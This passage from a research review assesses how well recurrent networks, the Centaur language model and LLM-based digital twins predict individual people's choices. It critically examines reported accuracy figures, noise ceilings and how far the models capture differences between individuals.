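Student networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best, and 50 units gave similar results. Even networks with two to four units beat every cognitive model with the same size of memory. The advantage was consistent across tasks, but Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the improvements as numerically modest.

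All of these human scores are for held-out choices by people the models already had data on. The researchers picked the test rounds at random from throughout each session, so a network predicting round 80 had often trained on rounds 79 and 81. They did this because people change how they play as they learn, so the end of a session would be a poor match for the beginning. They also used artificial data to check that the answers were not leaking into training.

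It is still an easier test than predicting later choices from earlier ones, which Saeb and colleagues recommend and which an assistant or advertiser would have to do. The results show that a small network can predict missing choices in a session it has mostly trained on. The poor stability of fitted learning rates over five weeks is a reason to doubt that it would predict the same person's choices a month later.

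Another advantage of small networks is that researchers can examine what they have learned. In one monkey, after a choice that brought no reward, the value of that option drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas ordinary Q-learning would move it towards zero. Adding this rule to Q-learning made its predictions almost as accurate as those of a two-unit network. Another small network showed that a monkey responded to rewards with a stronger preference for one option than for the other. Ji-An and colleagues found some of these patterns in several animals and others in only one, so their method is a plausible way to look for biases specific to one individual.

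Whether the network finds individual differences depends on seemingly minor training decisions. Earlier work enlarged limited datasets by adding copies of the records with the options swapped. This hides any preference for one side, so a group network trained on the enlarged data can't learn that a particular individual favors the left. In their mouse experiment, Ji-An and colleagues trained the teacher only on the original records so it could learn such preferences and pass them on to the student.

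### Replacing a reward-learning model piece by piece

If a recurrent network predicts choices better than Q-learning, Q-learning is missing something, but the comparison doesn't identify what. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replacing parts of a reward-learning model with neural networks and checking which replacements improved its predictions. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, who played blocks of 150 rounds with four options. Each option paid between 1 and 100 points, and the payouts drifted over time.

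They trained every model on 690 of the participants and tested it on another 86. These are therefore pooled models tested on strangers.

| Model | How it updates its values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward-learning model | Hand-written equations with six parameters | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Any function of an option's old value and its reward | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | As above, but can also use the values of the other options | 65.4% |
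| Memory-ANN | Uses a separate, flexible memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | No restrictions on how it combines choices, rewards and memory | 68.3% |

Eckstein and colleagues describe these scores as the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, but their formula raises e to the power of minus the average loss. The scores are therefore geometric means of the probabilities that each model assigned to the choices people made. Blind guessing would score 25%. The best reward-learning model has a negative log-likelihood of about 0.50, compared with about 0.38 for the recurrent network.

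Surprisingly, RL-ANN (second row) learned an update rule very close to the hand-written equation, although it could have learned almost any rule. It predicted no better than the equation, within the margin of error. This is hard to reconcile with the curved learning rule that LaFollette and colleagues discovered. Eckstein and colleagues' test on held-out people is the stronger evidence, but the tasks differed, and a rule for estimating a percentage may not apply to choosing between four drifting payouts.

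Giving the model more information improved its predictions. Context-ANN can treat a win of 50 points differently depending on whether the other options seem to be worth 10 points or 90. Memory-ANN also separates its memory from the values that drive its choices. In Q-learning, those values are the only memory, so two histories that produce the same values must lead to the same forecast. Memory-ANN tracked recent rewards and how rewarding the game had been over a longer period, and adjusted its response to the next reward accordingly.

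The restricted network predicted choices as well as the unrestricted one in this task, even though it had to follow several rules. For example, it processed rewards and past choices separately and then added the results.

People were more likely to stay with an option whose payoff had risen, for example from 40 points to 60, than with one whose payoff had fallen from 80 to 60, as if they expected the rise to continue. A model that relies on a running average rates the second option more highly. In simulated play, Context-ANN and Memory-ANN both reproduced people's preference, which the simpler models had missed.

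People also tended to stick with one option for a long time and then try all four in turn. They chose the same option 6.9 times in a row on average. RL-ANN averaged 4.5, Context-ANN 5.5 and Memory-ANN 7.5. Only Memory-ANN's average did not differ significantly from people's.

### How much of the gain is personal

The networks in the studies by Dezfouli and Eckstein had never trained on the test participants, so none of their gains can come from stored information about those people. The gains must come from a better account of how people in general learn, in-context adaptation to each person during the test, or both. Both papers acknowledge that adaptation may have contributed. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that a network could infer from someone's early choices whether they learn quickly or slowly, and use this to predict their later choices.

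Eckstein and colleagues' recurrent network outperformed the best reward-learning model by 7.7 percentage points, and their intermediate models give a rough idea of where that gain came from. Context-ANN, which stores little except the values that drive its choices, accounts for 4.8 of those points. It has limited room to track what sort of player it is predicting, so most of its gain probably comes from a better account of how people in general choose. The remaining 2.9 points appeared when the model gained a flexible memory, and could include adaptation to individuals.

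There is evidence that adaptation does not fully explain those 2.9 points either. The main quantity in Memory-ANN's reward memory, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to reward, rose and fell within a single session. It was also related to the same person's response times, even though the model had no data on them. Eckstein and colleagues say further analyses ruled out differences between people as the explanation for Memory-ANN's advantage, but that such differences may have contributed to some of the results.

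Ji-An and colleagues trained a separate network for each person, but the cognitive models they compared it with also had parameters fitted to each individual, so their results don't measure the benefit of personalization. The networks' advantage could come from more flexible equations or from what the teacher had learned about other people, rather than from knowledge of the individual. A fairer measure would compare the same network with and without the person's identity, as Luo and colleagues do.

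Much of the improvement also seems to come from patterns that many people share. Switching after a win, favoring rising rewards and trying each option in turn were common enough to show up in group averages. The rhythmic alternation in Dezfouli and colleagues' patients was less widespread, but it was still typical of a group.

*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* compares how well a reward-learning model and a recurrent network predict one person's choices, to judge whether the person is hard to predict because their choices are noisy or because the reward-learning model's equations miss a pattern. The method could distinguish these two causes in simulated players, whose true equations and noise levels the researchers knew.

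A good forecast may also reveal little about how someone responds to rewards. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* notes that predicting a repeat of the last choice already works well in this kind of data. In one of its tests, simulated players had four options and no built-in habit of repeating themselves. A language model trained to predict their choices had a negative log-likelihood of 0.39 when it received both choices and rewards, and 0.48 when it received only the choices, compared with 1.386 for guessing. Past choices are informative because people tend to keep choosing whatever has been rewarded. But an adversary in a bandit game steers people by controlling the rewards, so if it practices on a recurrent network, the network must also accurately predict how people respond to rewards.

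## A language model trained on psychology experiments

The recurrent networks that predict bandit players each learned a single game. Their inputs are choices and rewards, so a network trained on slot machines can't predict whether the same player would take $50 today over $100 next month. Text is more flexible because it can describe almost any experiment. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a single choice model that uses text to cover 160 experiments.

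### How Centaur makes a forecast

Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues rewrote each participant's session as a plain-English transcript, from the instructions to the last choice. In one sorting task, the participant saw a small white triangle, pressed R and learned that R was correct before seeing the next shape. Other transcripts cover bandit tasks, gambles, memory tests and the two-stage spaceship game.

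Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, already trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. In a transcript, the next word is sometimes the participant's choice, so the model can give a probability for each option without any added components. They then trained the model further on the transcripts, a step called fine-tuning. They counted only its errors in predicting human choices, not in predicting the wording of the instructions or the size of the payouts.

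Adjusting all 70 billion of the model's parameters would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers froze them and trained a small correction to each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of 8,000 × 8,000 weights, or 64 million numbers. The correction is the product of two smaller tables, one 8,000 × 8 and the other 8 × 8,000, which together hold only 128,000 numbers. Across the whole model, the added weights amounted to 0.15% of the original number, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

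The finished model has the same weights for every participant and no identity codes. It can still adapt in context, like a recurrent network, because its input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session.

### Predicting new participants

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the other 10%, almost a million choices in all. They compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 specialized models, mostly standard cognitive models for the task in question. Three further tests used experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

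| Test | Centaur | Cognitive models | Untuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Two-stage game with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Bandit game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | none | 1.92 |

The scores in the first row correspond to geometric-mean probabilities of about 0.64 for Centaur, 0.57 for the cognitive models and 0.56 for Llama. Centaur's improvement is clear but not dramatic, and it is an average over very different tasks. In a bandit game with four drifting options, where guessing gives 0.25, Centaur's probability was 0.50 and the cognitive model's was 0.40.

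The 0.64 is not an accuracy. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur was up to 64% accurate across a series of experiments, but in the paper that figure comes from one simulated study, in which participants guessed other people's moves in economic games.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. However, the table in their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, shows two narrow losses. One was in judging grammar. The other was in the horizon task, the bandit game with four forced choices before the free ones, where a simple reward-learning model scored 0.36 and Centaur 0.40 (lower is better).

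The other three rows of the table test progressively larger changes. Psych-101 contains the two-stage game with spaceships but not a version with magic carpets, and Centaur predicted the carpet players about as well as the spaceship players. The next test was a bandit game with three options, which none of the training bandits had. Centaur's large lead over the cognitive model here is less informative than its comparison with Llama (0.62), because the cognitive model was using parameters from the two-option horizon task and its 0.98 is barely better than guessing among three options (1.10).

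The last test used questions based on the US law school admission exam. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data, and they knew of no cognitive model that could sensibly generalize to it from the other experiments. Fine-tuning on those experiments still helped, but the probabilities remained low, at about 0.19 for Centaur and 0.15 for Llama.

### Beating the noise ceiling

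Noise in people's choices limits how well any model can predict them. Researchers call the estimated best possible score a noise ceiling. This ceiling is hard to calculate when each choice depends on earlier ones, as in most of Psych-101, so Binz and colleagues estimated it for only two experiments. People chose between gambles in one, and between smaller rewards now and larger ones later in the other.

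Centaur did substantially better than the ceiling in both, which is possible because the usual calculation of the ceiling treats each answer separately. In an experiment where half the participants always take the safe gamble and half always take the risky one, the best forecast for any single question is 50%, which gives a score of 0.693. But a model that is given one earlier answer from the same person can predict all the rest.

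When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each answer without the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models instead of beating them, and it reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling. This is good evidence that the earlier answers helped, but it doesn't show how. They might have revealed a person's taste for risk, or just a habit of pressing the same key. Oh and Gobet (2026) point out in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that each offer in the experiment with delayed rewards also depended on the previous answer. A model could therefore learn patterns in the procedure as well as in the person.

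### What the test shows about individuals

Because the test participants were new, any information Centaur had about one of them had to come from earlier choices in the same transcript. The preprint argues that to predict well, Centaur must infer things about the person who made the choices, and so must have some representation of that person. This is plausible, but the main test doesn't measure it. Measuring it would require swapping participants' records, as Asano and colleagues did.

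The cognitive models that Centaur outperformed used one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that this puts those models at a disadvantage, since researchers normally fit them to each participant and predict that participant's remaining choices. As with the recurrent networks, Centaur's lead could therefore come from adapting to individuals, from a better account of people in general, or from both.

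Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-stage game, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. Some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated first choices that had led to a reward, and others did both, in a distribution much like that of real players. The researchers conclude that Centaur captures the whole population, not only the average participant.

Reproducing the population's mix of strategies is an achievement, but it is different from identifying one person's strategy. If half of all players are planners, a program that flips a coin and then simulates either a planner or a non-planner will reproduce that mix perfectly without any information about whether a particular player is a planner. To show that Centaur can identify a player's strategy, a researcher would need to give it the first part of a real player's session, have it simulate the rest, and check whether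 the simulated choices have the same planning weight as the player's actual remaining choices.

### Does Centaur use the task or only past choices?

The most prominent criticism is that Centaur's predictions depend too little on the experiment. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it predicted people best, using three altered versions of each transcript. The first had no instructions, the second had a misleading instruction to always answer J, and the third had only the sequence of past choices.

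Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with misleading ones, and on two of the four when it was given only the past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. But it did best with the original transcript on every task, so it was making some use of the removed material.

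The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it may appear. The rest of the transcript showed that the participant did not always press J, so a good forecaster should have ignored the instruction. With the instructions removed, the transcript still recorded in detail what the participant saw, chose and won, so a reader could often work out the rules. The result with only past choices is harder to dismiss.

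In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur outperformed cognitive models even without any description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it was not given past choices. Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

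Oh and Gobet tested this explanation more broadly, though not on Centaur. They fine-tuned smaller language models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's improvement over guessing remained after each change to the transcript. For example, suppose guessing scores 0.693, where lower scores are better, and a model scores 0.493 with the full text and 0.533 without the instructions. Its improvement over guessing falls from 0.20 to 0.16, so 80% of it remains.

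| Transcript | Improvement over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Vague wording in place of what people saw and won ("some points") | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the details of what people saw and won mattered a lot. Oh and Gobet conclude that past choices alone can't explain the models' success. They reconcile this with Xie and Zhu's result by noting that past choices were enough in the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across all 27 tasks.

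A forecaster with no useful information can score 0% by guessing, so a model with a negative percentage is making confident mistakes. Part of the drop could come from the format of the altered transcripts, which may look unlike anything in the model's training data. Training a new model on the altered transcripts would give a better estimate of how much information they contain.

A second experiment by Oh and Gobet avoids the vague wording. They shuffled the earlier part of each transcript and checked whether the forecasts changed. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, order should not matter, and the fine-tuned models' forecasts barely changed. In the task with delayed rewards, where each offer depended on the previous answer, the forecasts did change. These results are hard to explain if the models just continue a pattern of key presses.

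Together, these tests suggest that such models rely heavily on past choices and outcomes and only slightly on instructions. This flaw is minor when a model forecasts the next choice in a familiar game, but it would be serious if the model had to predict how a person would react to a differently worded request, because only the wording would change.

### Centaur as a simulated participant

Predicting a real player's next choice is easier than playing like a person for a whole session. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit game in which one machine pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 choices. A model that repeats the player's last choice will usually be right, because people rarely switch machines. When the same model plays on its own, it has no real player to copy and may never switch.

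In this game, Centaur forecast choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well to the swap when it played the game itself. In some runs it stuck with the first machine to the end. The choices it forecast came from a simulated Q-learner rather than from people, so this part of the study doesn't measure how well Centaur imitates humans.

Human data were available for the other two tasks. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one. Centaur's forecasts were about as good as the cognitive model's, but it did not reproduce this difference when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task and won about as many points (54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people). Both results could be correct, because Binz and colleagues measured overall exploration and winnings, while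 Namazova and colleagues looked at how behavior changed with the number of choices left.

The third task, a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, is not in Psych-101. Centaur was worse than a specialized model at both forecasting and playing. It kept using the old rule, or abandoned the correct one, far more often than people do.

Errors of this kind can build up when Centaur simulates a player on its own, because each uncharacteristic choice becomes part of its input and makes the next one less realistic. Forecasting a real person avoids this because the person's actual choices are added to the input instead. An adversary that practices on a simulated player needs the simulation to stay realistic through a long session, which is harder than forecasting the next choice well.

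Other critics object to Centaur as a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. This is a fair objection to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but it would matter little to a company that only wants to predict what its customers will do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. This is a more practical problem, because anyone using Centaur to plan a new way of influencing people would face it too.

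### Replies and later models

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to these criticisms, and they had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study when the site published its article. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), introduced Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. On tasks new to Centaur, its predictions were better than untuned Llama's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, a modest gain that memorizing its training experiments could not have produced.

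The same paper found that turning a language model into an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their untuned versions by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and models trained to reason did worse by 0.14. The gap was larger in newer models. An off-the-shelf assistant is therefore not the best available model of human choices, though Centaur's results suggest that further training on such choices can more than make up the difference.

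Psych-201 also includes personal details such as age, education, nationality and questionnaire results, which Psych-101 mostly lacked. Adding these to the prompt barely changed how well ordinary language models predicted individuals (by −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations). It helped no more in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. These models had not been specially trained to use such details, so a model trained on them might do better.

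Predicting choices in well-studied situations may not require a large model. In Oh and Gobet's work, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of Centaur's size, matched their reproduction of Centaur on new people in familiar experiments when it was given enough added weights. All eight of their main models scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on this test. (They gave each task equal weight, so these scores are not comparable with Centaur's 0.44.) Each doubling of the training data brought a smaller gain. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, however, the scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did clearly better.

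None of these models trained on the same person in more than one experiment, because neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 links a person's records across studies. Asano and colleagues collected new data on the same people across several tasks and used it to train Cross-Centaur, which predicts a person's choices in one task from their record in another. The public version of the dataset covers 591 people, most of whom completed six of 12 tasks, including bandit tasks, gambles and games about sharing money.

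Cross-Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur even when the two tasks were of different kinds. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.83 to 0.79 for bandit games and from 0.80 to 0.72 for choices involving risk or delay. Some of this improvement may come from training on these particular tasks, so the comparison with Centaur may overstate how much the person's own record helped.

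## Language models that imitate a particular person

Cross-Centaur needed special training before it could use a person's record from one task to predict their choices in another. A digital twin doesn't need that training. Researchers put one person's past answers into the prompt of an ordinary language model, tell the model to respond as that person, and ask it a new question. The same model can imitate a retired teacher and then a student without any change to its weights. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that every twin loses information, because no set of answers fully captures a person. The practical issue is how well a twin preserves the differences between people.

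### Building a twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making digital twins. They surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. The 500 questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, classic experiments on decision biases, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. A program turns one participant's questions and answers into text, adds a new question without its answer, and sends the text to the model.

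For the first test, Toubia and colleagues held out the bias experiments and the product questions and built the twins from everything else. The twins' answers were about 72% accurate.

Interviews are another source of material. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They used the transcripts, which averaged about 6,500 words, to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), personality scores, and choices in games played for real money.

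### What "85% as accurate" means

People don't always give the same answer twice. When Toubia and colleagues repeated their held-out questions about two weeks later, participants' new answers predicted their old ones with 81.72% accuracy. Dividing the twins' 72% by this figure gives a relative accuracy of 88%. The same calculation gave 85% on the General Social Survey in the first version of the interview study. Twins that had only demographic details reached about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

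The division is reasonable, because no twin should lose marks for missing an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But it makes weak forecasts look strong, since a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual scores far above zero. The latest version of Park and colleagues' study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes the figures needed to see this:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
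|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the same answer for everyone is already "75% as accurate" as the participants themselves, so a fairer scale starts from that baseline. The interview closes half of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close two thirds of it, while demographics close hardly any. Information about the individual therefore improves accuracy substantially.

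Some of that information is close to the answer, though. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still state the answer to about one remaining question in ten and give a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Inferring such a fact is useful, but it isn't the same as predicting a decision. Several of the researchers also have a stake in Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

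### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. The team, which includes most of the researchers behind Twin-2K-500, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their outcomes and main measures of performance in advance.

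Peng and colleagues gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to over 500 questions, this time including the bias experiments. They also gave the same new questions to twins with only 14 demographic details, to the language model with no personal data, and to a program that answered at random.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
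| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over no personal data at all. Its lead over demographics, 0.002, was not statistically significant. (The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

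The choice of language model doesn't seem to explain the result. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the best overall scores, 0.752 for accuracy and 0.232 for correlation. Using Centaur as the base model made the twins worse.

### Why accuracy is high and correlation is low

Peng and colleagues measure accuracy more generously than by the percentage of choices a model gets right. For each question, they take the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divide it by the length of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A twin scores zero only if it picks one end of the scale when the person picked the other, so even random answers average 0.629.

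People's answers also tend to cluster, so a twin can have high accuracy without capturing how people differ. If a third of participants answer 3, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5, a twin that always predicts 4 has an accuracy of 0.89.

Correlation across people shows, for one question at a time, whether the people whose twins give higher answers also give higher answers themselves. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from accuracy with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

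A similar pattern appeared in the real data. On a question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

That question was unusually favorable. An average correlation of 0.197 corresponds to explaining about 4% of the variation between people, compared with 2% for demographics. A company ranking a million customers might profit from a signal this weak, but the signal is nearly useless for predicting what one particular customer will do.

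The twins' own limitations only partly explain their low correlation. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with full records from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Either the 500 answers contain little information about these outcomes or both methods fail to find it. The twins matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, without being trained on anyone's answers to the new question. This is impressive, but much of it reflects knowledge of people in general.

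### Correlating across questions

The first version of the interview study reported correlations much higher than 0.197. Peng and colleagues explain that the first version calculated correlations across questions for each participant, instead of across participants for each question.

Suppose a survey asks people how much they enjoy holidays, traffic jams and visits to the dentist. Almost everyone rates holidays far above the other two. If a twin gives the average answer to every question, its answers will correlate strongly with nearly any participant's. But it gives the same answers for everyone, so it can't identify the person who dreads the dentist most.

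In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for six other language models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks the correlations across people were within the range expected by chance.

The same issue probably affects the personality results in Park and colleagues' latest version. Twins with only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' personality scores, but their average error was no smaller than the error from predicting the sample's average personality for everyone. Only correlation across people matters for finding idiosyncratic biases.

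### How far twins depart from the generic answer

The twins' answers in Peng and colleagues' study varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal data (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they imitated (0.252). Giving the model a person's record moved its answers in roughly the right direction, but not far enough.

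Park and colleagues found the opposite on the General Social Survey. Twins given a person's interview and survey answers matched that person's responses on 73% of questions and a generic simulation's responses on 64%. Twins given only demographics matched the generic simulation more often than the person.

The results most likely differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. A long interview about someone's life and opinions is good evidence about their other opinions, but many of the outcomes Peng and colleagues measured were reactions to new situations. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews greatly improved predictions of attitudes but not of choices in the money games, which supports this explanation.

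Collecting more of the same material may not help much. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. For HugAgent, a smaller study described in Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), researchers interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best model inferred their current beliefs with 77.56% accuracy, but predicted their answers under new hypothetical conditions with only 68.61% accuracy. Participants' own consistency was 85.66%. Longer interviews made one model's predictions about new conditions worse.

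HugAgent also scored predictions of whether people would change their minds separately from predictions of which way they would change. Anyone trying to influence a person would need to know both. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's view would change only 49.36% of the time. When it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.89% of the time.

### Twins that are too rational

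Many twins give correct answers that the people they imitate don't know, and make fewer mistakes, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. On questions with objectively correct answers, their twins tended to get everything right. The twins also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

The pattern reversed when the experiment was famous. People tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. A twin that displays a well-known bias may therefore be reproducing published findings instead of imitating the person.

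Zhang and Ma found further examples in the Twin-2K-500 tasks:

- **Anchoring.** People who see a high or low number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa drift towards that number. Twins built on three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, between 93% and almost 100% of the time.
- **Omission bias.** Many people would rather risk harm by doing nothing than cause a smaller harm by acting. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it. Among twins from five of the models, refusals ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.
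- **Probability matching.** If one outcome comes up 70% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on it every time, but many people bet on it only about 70% of the time. Only 30% of participants used the best strategy, while all of the models did.

The six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that Toubia and colleagues had tested in people. The problem is less severe in some models than in others, and the best of the six, DeepSeek V4-Flash, did considerably better than the rest. Frontier models still have the problem, though. Park and colleagues' twins, built on Claude Opus 5.5, made choices in the money games that were too close to the ones that earn the most. With interviews and survey answers, the twins had an average error of 0.29 of the scale, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for people's own answers two weeks later.

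When every twin picks the rational answer, the twins' answers can't be used to rank people by bias. If each twin instead underestimated its person's bias by the same amount, the twins would still show who is most biased, and a simple correction would fix the error. Zhang and Ma tried correcting average errors on personality questions, and this barely improved the correlations across people.

The standard tests of bias make it even harder to check a twin against the person it imitates. In 11 of the 16 experiments, each participant saw only one version of the question. For example, one group chose between medical programs described in terms of lives saved, and another group saw the same programs described in terms of deaths. The difference between the groups shows that wording affects answers on average, but nobody knows what a particular participant would have answered under the other wording.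 A twin could predict every recorded answer and still be wrong about how strongly the wording affects that person.

### Describing a person by a few scores

A prompt can contain a few trait scores instead of a long record. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) tell a language model that it is a player with, for example, altruism of 2 out of 5 and risk aversion of 4 out of 5, and then have it play economic games. They call this list of scores a type vector. Three traits with five levels each give 125 possible types.

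The researchers had data from 1,734 people who had each played at least five of ten roles in games about risk, trust, sharing and competition. For each person, they searched for the type that brought the model's choices closest to that person's. Without a type, the model's median error was 0.288 of the range of possible choices. A type with one trait cut this to 0.132, and adding two more traits gave most of the remaining improvement. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were the best set of three traits for matching the overall pattern of play. For 448 people, even the closest type missed by more than 10% of the range on average.

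This fit is to choices the researchers had already seen, and some of it comes from having many types to pick from. Nonsense traits, such as fondness for the smell of old books, also improved the fit, though adding more of them soon stopped helping.

The harder test was to find a person's type from the other games and use it to predict a game that the search had not included. Jackson and colleagues compared the errors with those of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the held-out game:

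| Prediction | Error relative to the trained model |
|---|---|
| Person's type, from other games | 1.11 |
| Choice of a randomly selected person | 1.43 |
| Random guess | 1.73 |

The types came within 11% of the trained model without using any human choices from the held-out game. That figure is slightly optimistic because it uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game. In seven of the ten games, one or two traits were enough.

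It is less clear how much the types capture about individuals. A randomly selected person's choice is a poor benchmark because that person's own quirks add to the error. Predicting the median choice for everyone would do better. If choices followed a bell curve, the median's error would be about 29% lower than the random person's, or roughly 1.01 on this scale. Real choices in these games are more clustered than a bell curve, so the true figure could be different, but a forecast that ignores individuals might match or beat the types.

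*Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents ATHENA, a system that combines an equation for a demographic group with a text description for each member. A language model first searches for an equation that predicts the group's choices from features such as cost and travel time. ATHENA then writes the personal descriptions and revises them in response to prediction errors. On travel and vaccination choices, its F1 score, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, was at least 6.5% higher than that of the best competing method. Removing either the equation or the personal descriptions lowered performance by at least 18%, which suggests that the descriptions added predictive information beyond the group's habits.

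### Learning from purchases

Language models can be trained on what people bought instead of what they say in surveys they would do. Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Large Behavior Model*, trained a language model on about 160,000 purchases by 1,500 customers of a retailer. All three work for Amity, a technology company. For each customer, a program adds a summary of earlier purchases to the prompt, including favorite categories, price sensitivity and use of promotions. The test used later shopping trips by the same customers.

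The tasks were to predict purchases, rule out products the customer didn't buy, complete a partly filled basket and predict responses to promotions. The trained model averaged 88.7%, and GPT-5.5 averaged 80.1%.

Much of the model's success depended on evidence in the prompt, which a simple program found by searching the customer's purchase history. In a harder version of the test, the model scored close to chance without evidence about relevant purchases and about 60% when the prompt named similar products. When a single line spelled out the similarity, it scored 95.9%, compared with 73.4% for GPT-5.5.

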